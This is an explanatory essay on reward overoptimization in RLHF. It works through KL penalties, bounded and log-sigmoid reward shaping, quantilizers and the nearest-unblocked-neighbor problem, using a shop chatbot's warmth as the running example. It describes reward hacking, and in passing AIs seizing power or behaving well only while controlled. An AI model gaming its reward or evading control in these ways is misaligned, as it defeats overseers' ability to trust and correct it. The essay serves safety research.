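$$\mathbb{E}_P[s(x)]-\beta\,D(P\,\|\,Q)$$

Here β is the price of one nat of KL divergence, in points of score. To find the best P, consider the distribution

$$P^*(x)=\frac{Q(x)\,e^{s(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

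where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for s(x) and substituting the result into the first expression turns it into

$$\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D(P\,\|\,P^*)$$

Z doesn't depend on P. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is 0 only if the two distributions are the same. So the best P is P*, the reference distribution multiplied by e^(s/β) and rescaled.

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change P*, because Z cancels it, but a nonlinear change to the scores does, even if the replies keep the same ranking. Suppose the shop's chatbot already writes ordinary friendly replies, so that Q is a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. With the log-odds score 2x, P* is normal with the same spread and a mean of 1 + 2/β. At β = 1 the mean is 3. At β = 0.05 it is 41, far warmer than anything a person could write.

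Suppose the score is instead the probability of being friendly, 1/(1+e^(−2x)), which ranks replies in the same order. The most likely value is then about 1.16 at β = 1 and 1.88 at β = 0.05. Moving from x = 3 to x = 5 adds 4 points to the log-odds but only 0.0024 to the probability, so the extra warmth does little to offset the penalty. The probability still keeps rising with x, so bounding the score slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

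A score that is completely flat at the top prevents caricature. Hampton's membership curve reaches 1 at x = 0.5 in the running example, so every reply above 0.5 has the same score. However small β is, those replies keep the proportions they had relative to each other in the reference distribution, and the median reply is never warmer than 1.40.

In best-of-n, a program keeps the highest-scoring of n replies. It picks the same reply whether it uses the log-odds or the probability, because both rank replies in the same order. Only the flat score, Hampton's curve, makes a difference. With that score, several replies will usually tie for first place, and the program can choose among them at random instead of taking the warmest.

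### Experiments with flattened rewards

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a scale from the goal of training. They call a reply good if judges would prefer it to a reference reply that is already good enough. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where σ(y) = 1/(1+e^(−y)), r is the reply's reward and r_ref is the reference reply's. To get the replies that the chatbot would have written anyway, given that they are good, Bayes' rule tells us to multiply each reply's old probability by its probability of being good. The formula for P* does exactly this at β = 1 if the score is

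$$s=\ln\sigma(r-r_{ref})$$

This *log-sigmoid* score rises almost as fast as the reward for replies that score well below the reference reply, and levels off for replies that score above it. Suppose 99% of judges prefer one reply to the reference and 99.9% prefer another. At β = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the second reply's probability relative to the first by 10, while training on the log-sigmoid score multiplies it by 1.01. The researchers doubt that a learned reward could reliably tell two such replies apart anyway.

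They suggest a reference reward at the 85th percentile of ordinary replies, which is x = 2.04 in the running example. The most likely warmth is then:

| β | Raw log-odds | Log-sigmoid | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.02 | 1.16 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 2.80 | 1.47 |
| 0.05 | 41 | 3.41 | 1.88 |
| 0.001 | 2,001 | 5.13 | 3.37 |

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful or harmless, using many values of β. At every KL divergence, two other models rated replies from chatbots trained on the log-sigmoid score above those from chatbots trained on the raw reward. Chatbots trained on the raw reward turned more and more answers into lists, or told people to see a doctor, therapist or lawyer. Both exaggerations were much rarer with the log-sigmoid score.

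Neither half of the formula worked alone. Subtracting the reference reward without the log-sigmoid only shifts all rewards for a question by the same amount. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference made results worse, presumably because rewards have no natural zero, so the curve bends at an arbitrary point.

The same scale helps to combine two requirements. Suppose judges prefer one reply to the reference 90% of the time for helpfulness and 90% for harmlessness, and prefer another reply 45% and 99% of the time. The raw rewards add up to the same total for both replies. The log-sigmoid scores favor the balanced reply, because adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, giving 0.81 for the first reply and 0.45 for the second. With this score, the shop's optimizer could no longer make up for a wrong delivery time by adding warmth.

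A newer comparison, *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), is less favorable to the log-sigmoid. It tests several scales for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on Gemma2-2B, a small Google model. The paper's own method uses σ(r − r_ref) as the reward, without the logarithm, and takes replies from the starting model as the reference. The reward is then the reward model's prediction of how often judges would prefer the new reply to one from the starting model.

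They trained each version once through the data and had another model compare its answers with the starting model's. The win rates below include a correction for length:

| Reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no optimization | 50% | 899 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running average | 0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
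| Rescaled to the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The raw reward ruined the model, and the log-sigmoid left it slightly worse than at the start. Clipping probably failed because its limits follow the running average, so the ceiling rises with the rewards. With a fixed ceiling, lower values gave better answers.

Fu and colleagues conclude that a reward should be bounded and should rise quickly before leveling off. The evidence for the bound is good, but the evidence for the shape is weaker, since simple rescaling did nearly as well as the sigmoid. Rescaling also weakens optimization, because dividing every score by 10 has the same effect on P* as multiplying β by 10. The researchers found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 improved answers by itself. They compared the methods only at β = 0.005, which is very low, so some of the benefit may come from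 weaker optimization. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models at equal KL divergence.

Some of the benefit also seems to come from steadier training. Large rewards destabilize the *critic*, a second network that many training methods use to predict future reward. The sigmoid helped less with a method that has no critic and made little difference with a Qwen model that was stable without it.

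The sigmoid hardly improved the model's peak quality during training, but it kept answers good for longer, which gave engineers more time to stop. The reward curve also leveled off during that period, giving them a signal to stop without extra testing. Two of the researchers checked 200 comparisons by hand and preferred the new answers in 70% and 71.5% of them, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%. This supports the judge, but the check was small and the researchers knew which result they hoped to find.

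### Exaggerated cases as bad examples

A flatter scale slows the drift toward warmer replies but doesn't reverse it. To reverse it, the shop can add gushing replies marked as bad, so that the score peaks and then falls as replies get warmer. In the same way, people's ratings stayed highest at aqua when the colors on both sides of it went unrewarded. But the score peaks only for features that the bad examples exaggerate.

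Let y measure how often a reply uses the customer's name. Friendly replies have an average of 1 for both warmth and names, and curt replies have an average of −1 for both. Gushing replies have an average warmth of 3 but use names as often as friendly ones do. All the spreads are 1, the two features are independent within each group, and curt and gushing replies are each half as common as friendly ones. The ratio of bad to friendly density is then

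$$\tfrac12\,e^{-2x-2y}+\tfrac12\,e^{2x-4}$$

For any y, the best warmth is x = 1 − y/2. At y = 1, the best reply has a warmth of 0.5 and is friendly with probability 0.953. At y = 5, the best warmth is −1.5 and the probability is 0.9991. This second reply is colder than the average curt one. It repeats the customer's name over and over because the gushing examples stopped the optimizer from adding warmth but not from adding names.

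Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, calls this the *nearest unblocked neighbor* problem. An AI given a list of forbidden behaviors may find a similar behavior that isn't on the list. Carlsmith is writing about AIs that might seize power, but the same problem arises for a chatbot with a list of forbidden kinds of gushing.

The shop could run the optimizer, mark its worst replies as bad, retrain the score and repeat. This is worth doing, but the experiments with fooling images suggest that the list of bad replies will never be complete. The shop should also include some very warm replies that it wants, marked as good. Otherwise the retrained score may penalize warmth in general, as AlexNet seems to have rejected a whole drawing style.

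Keeping the optimizer close to ordinary replies offers some protection against exaggerations that nobody thought to penalize. *when to use quantilization*, a post on the LessWrong forum, points out that a teacher may forget to penalize some possible failures but is unlikely to leave out mistakes that the teacher often makes. The failures missing from the shop's list are therefore probably rare in ordinary replies, so an optimizer that stays close to those replies will seldom produce them.

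### Penalties, thresholds and quantilizers

A KL penalty is one way to stay close to the reference distribution, but it limits only an average. Suppose a meaningless string has a probability of one in a trillion under the reference distribution and, by mistake, a score of a million. Raising its probability to one in a thousand increases the average score by 1,000 but the KL divergence by only about 0.02 nats. Fu and colleagues cite work from 2024 showing that a KL penalty can fail when a reward has very large errors of this kind.

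Bounding the score limits that problem. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the formula for P* can make a reply at most e^(1/β) times as likely as before. This maximum is 2.7 at β = 1, 148 at β = 0.2 and 485 million at β = 0.05, so it is useful only when β isn't too small.

The shop could instead accept any reply whose score passes a threshold. The encyclopedia entry *soft optimizer* warns that such a rule permits mild solutions but doesn't exclude extreme ones, which also pass. The result depends on where the candidates come from. A search that begins with curt replies will tend to find an easily reached borderline case. If the program draws ordinary replies at random and keeps the first that passes, it chooses randomly from the passing replies, in their usual proportions.

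Jessica Taylor turned this into a precise proposal, the *quantilizer*, in a 2016 paper. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes it. A quantilizer sorts ordinary options by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighting each option by how common it is. In the running example, the top 10% of replies average 2.75 in warmth and the top 1% average 3.67.

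Its main attraction is a guarantee about harms that the score misses. Let c(x) be the cost of such harm from option x. A quantilizer never makes an option more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so if costs are never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c(x)]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_Q[c(x)]$$

Suppose one ordinary reply in 10,000 promises a refund that the shop doesn't owe, at a cost of $50. The average cost is then half a cent per reply. However flawed the score is, choosing from the top 10% of replies by score can raise that average to at most 5 cents, and choosing from the top 1% can raise it to at most 50 cents.

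This argument requires every option's harm to be zero or more, because large hidden benefits could otherwise cancel large hidden harms in the average over ordinary options. If that average were zero, a limit of ten times the average would also be zero, even though a quantilizer might pick mostly the harmful options. The guarantee also offers little protection if ordinary options are already dangerous.

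Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, since no reply is more than n times as likely to win as to come up in a single draw. The quantilizer gets a higher score for the same limit:

| Method | KL divergence (nats) | Average warmth | Replies at 5 or beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies | 0 | 1.00 | 1 in 32,000 |
| Best of 10 | 1.4 | 2.54 | 1 in 3,200 |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 2.3 | 2.75 | 1 in 3,200 |
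| KL penalty, score 2x, β = 0.93 | 2.3 | 3.15 | 1 in 31 |

The last two methods move equally far from the reference distribution by the usual measure, but the KL penalty produces about a hundred times as many replies like the one with the hearts. Taylor proved that no method can do better than a quantilizer at the same worst-case limit. According to *explained simply quantilizers*, this holds if all the designer knows about the true costs is that they are limited on average for ordinary behavior. A designer who knows more, for example that names and hearts are the likely problem, may be able to do better.

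The limit can be reached, as with the reward model from the last section that ranks every reply correctly except that it puts the worst 1% at the top. Choosing from its top 10% returns one of those bad replies a tenth of the time, and choosing from its top 1% always returns one. A smaller q therefore means harder optimization but not necessarily better results.

One precaution is to discard the highest-scoring replies as well. Choosing replies that score between the 90th and 99th percentiles would avoid every bad reply in that example. Even if the score had no errors, this would lower the average warmth only from 2.75 to 2.65.

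According to MIRI, ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and also where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. Part of the problem with repetition is that increases in probability multiply. Choosing from the top 10% of replies can make a given reply ten times as likely, so if a chatbot does this for six turns, some conversations could become a million times as likely as before.

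### How to find where endorsement ends

None of these calculations tells the shop which β or q to use. It can find out by generating replies at several strengths, mixing them so that reviewers don't know which is which, and asking separately whether each reply is friendly and whether they would send it. Reviewers also need the facts of the case, such as whether the parcel is lost. Their answers might look like this (the percentages are made up):

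| Replies kept | Average warmth | Friendly? | Would send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 86% | 74% |
| Top 50% | 1.80 | 97% | 85% |
| Top 10% | 2.75 | 99% | 88% |
| Top 1% | 3.67 | 99% | 57% |
| Top 0.1% | 4.37 | 98% | 21% |

Endorsement ends somewhere between the top 10% and the top 1%, so the shop could test 5% and 2% next. The answers about friendliness don't reveal the change, because the replies are still friendly even as they become caricatures. If the friendliness and endorsement columns fell together, the optimizer would more likely be producing replies that aren't friendly.

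A small sample can miss rare but serious failures. If reviewers accept all of 300 replies, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are unacceptable, but there could still be thousands of bad replies in a million. Reviewers should also see some replies in batches, because a single mention of goblins wouldn't reveal a habit of mentioning them.

The sigmoid reward provides a second check because it predicts how often judges will prefer the new reply. If the average reward is 0.9, they should prefer it about nine times in ten. Fu and colleagues found that such predictions matched the actual win rate well until overoptimization began. So if the average reward is 0.9 but reviewers prefer the new replies only six times in ten, overoptimization has probably begun.

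The shop should keep some of these reviews out of the training data. Carlsmith makes a similar suggestion about tests that search for bad behavior in AIs. Once engineers train on a test, passing it is weaker evidence that the system will behave well elsewhere.

### The price of staying ordinary

One participant in the argument about the "faciest possible thing" objected that methods like these give up quality for typicality. Little quality is lost if good results are common among ordinary ones, as with faces. But if the best result is something nobody has made before, staying close to ordinary outputs may rule it out. The participant thought this made the methods unusable for planning, since most good futures would look strange to us now.

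Under a KL penalty of strength β, a rare reply becomes as likely as one that used to be k times as common only if its score is higher by β ln k. If β = 1 and k is a billion, the rare reply must score 20.7 points higher. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that means only one judge in a billion would prefer the common reply. A quantilizer is stricter, since choosing from the top 10% can make the rare reply at most ten times as likely, however good it is.

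So the objection is right about unfamiliar results. It matters little to a shop telling customers where their parcels are, but much more to someone looking for a new drug. MIRI's summary acknowledges that settling for good strategies reduces both the benefits and the risks of very capable systems. The experiments with bounded rewards don't refute the objection, because they used conversations in which an ordinary model could already write a good reply.

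A designer can recover some of the lost quality by changing the reference distribution. Reviewers could pick out unfamiliar results they endorse, engineers could train the model to produce more of them, and the optimizer could start again from the retrained model. If the new replies regained a spread of 1, a second round of choosing from the top 10% would raise the average warmth from 2.75 to 4.51. The limit on hidden harm would also grow from ten times to a hundred times the original, so each round needs its own check. This process is slow and depends on people recognizing good unfamiliar results.

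### Must a safe goal survive extreme optimization?

Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote his essay shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, thinks people in this debate often demand too much of AI systems. He grants that an AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals extremely hard would produce a result nearly worthless to people. But he thinks we should build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and that such AIs don't need goals that would still give good results when pursued to the extreme.

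He compares recognizing cats in unusual photographs with making "the maximally cat-like image". He expects recognition to need a less exact concept of a cat, because it doesn't involve searching for the image that best fits the concept. Similarly, an honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest action possible.

The faulty reward model works much better as a filter than as a target. If the shop uses it to accept the better-scoring half of ordinary replies, 2% of the accepted replies are bad, but if the shop uses it to pick the highest-scoring of 500 replies, the pick is bad 99% of the time.

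A filter is only this safe if no other goal rewards its mistakes. If the shop also wants the reply that sells the most, and the wrongly accepted replies happen to sell well, the optimizer will find them. Carlsmith's worry about unblocked neighbors concerns this kind of conflict between a goal and a constraint. He also thinks a constraint needs enough weight to hold against the goal, but not so much that the system becomes too cautious to be useful. He hopes to limit the harm partly by restricting what the AI can do.

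Yudkowsky and Soares expect capable systems to optimize hard whether or not anyone wants them to. *Can we just make it lazy?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies won't sell lazy AIs because customers want persistent ones. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, on the same website, imagines a huge international effort to train an AI not to push too hard. They predict "something like a surface patch" that wouldn't last as people kept pushing the system until it could, for example, cure cancer. They add that even lasting laziness wouldn't be safe.

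A reader commenting on the GreaterWrong copy of *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI that cared only about its reward would behave well for as long as people could control it, so we could learn little from that behavior about what it would do once they couldn't.

I think Carlsmith is right about the shop's chatbot and about any system whose designer sets the strength of the search. The number n in best-of-n is set in the code and won't rise unless someone changes it. Companies also have a reason to keep such numbers moderate, since the raw reward in Fu and colleagues' experiment produced a model that nobody would buy. For these systems, a bounded score, a limit on distance from ordinary outputs and regular checks by people should prevent most caricatures.

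An AI that makes its own long plans is a harder case. It might get around a constraint in ways its designers never tested, and how hard it searches may depend on what it learned in training rather than on a setting they can read. Yudkowsky and Soares make a serious point about incentives here, because persistence at difficult tasks is worth money in a way that extra hearts are not. But they also predict that a trained limit would be only a surface patch, and they offer no experiment that tests this. *aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs* describes research on agents that don't maximize an objective, which would make the limit part of the design instead of something the agent has to learn.
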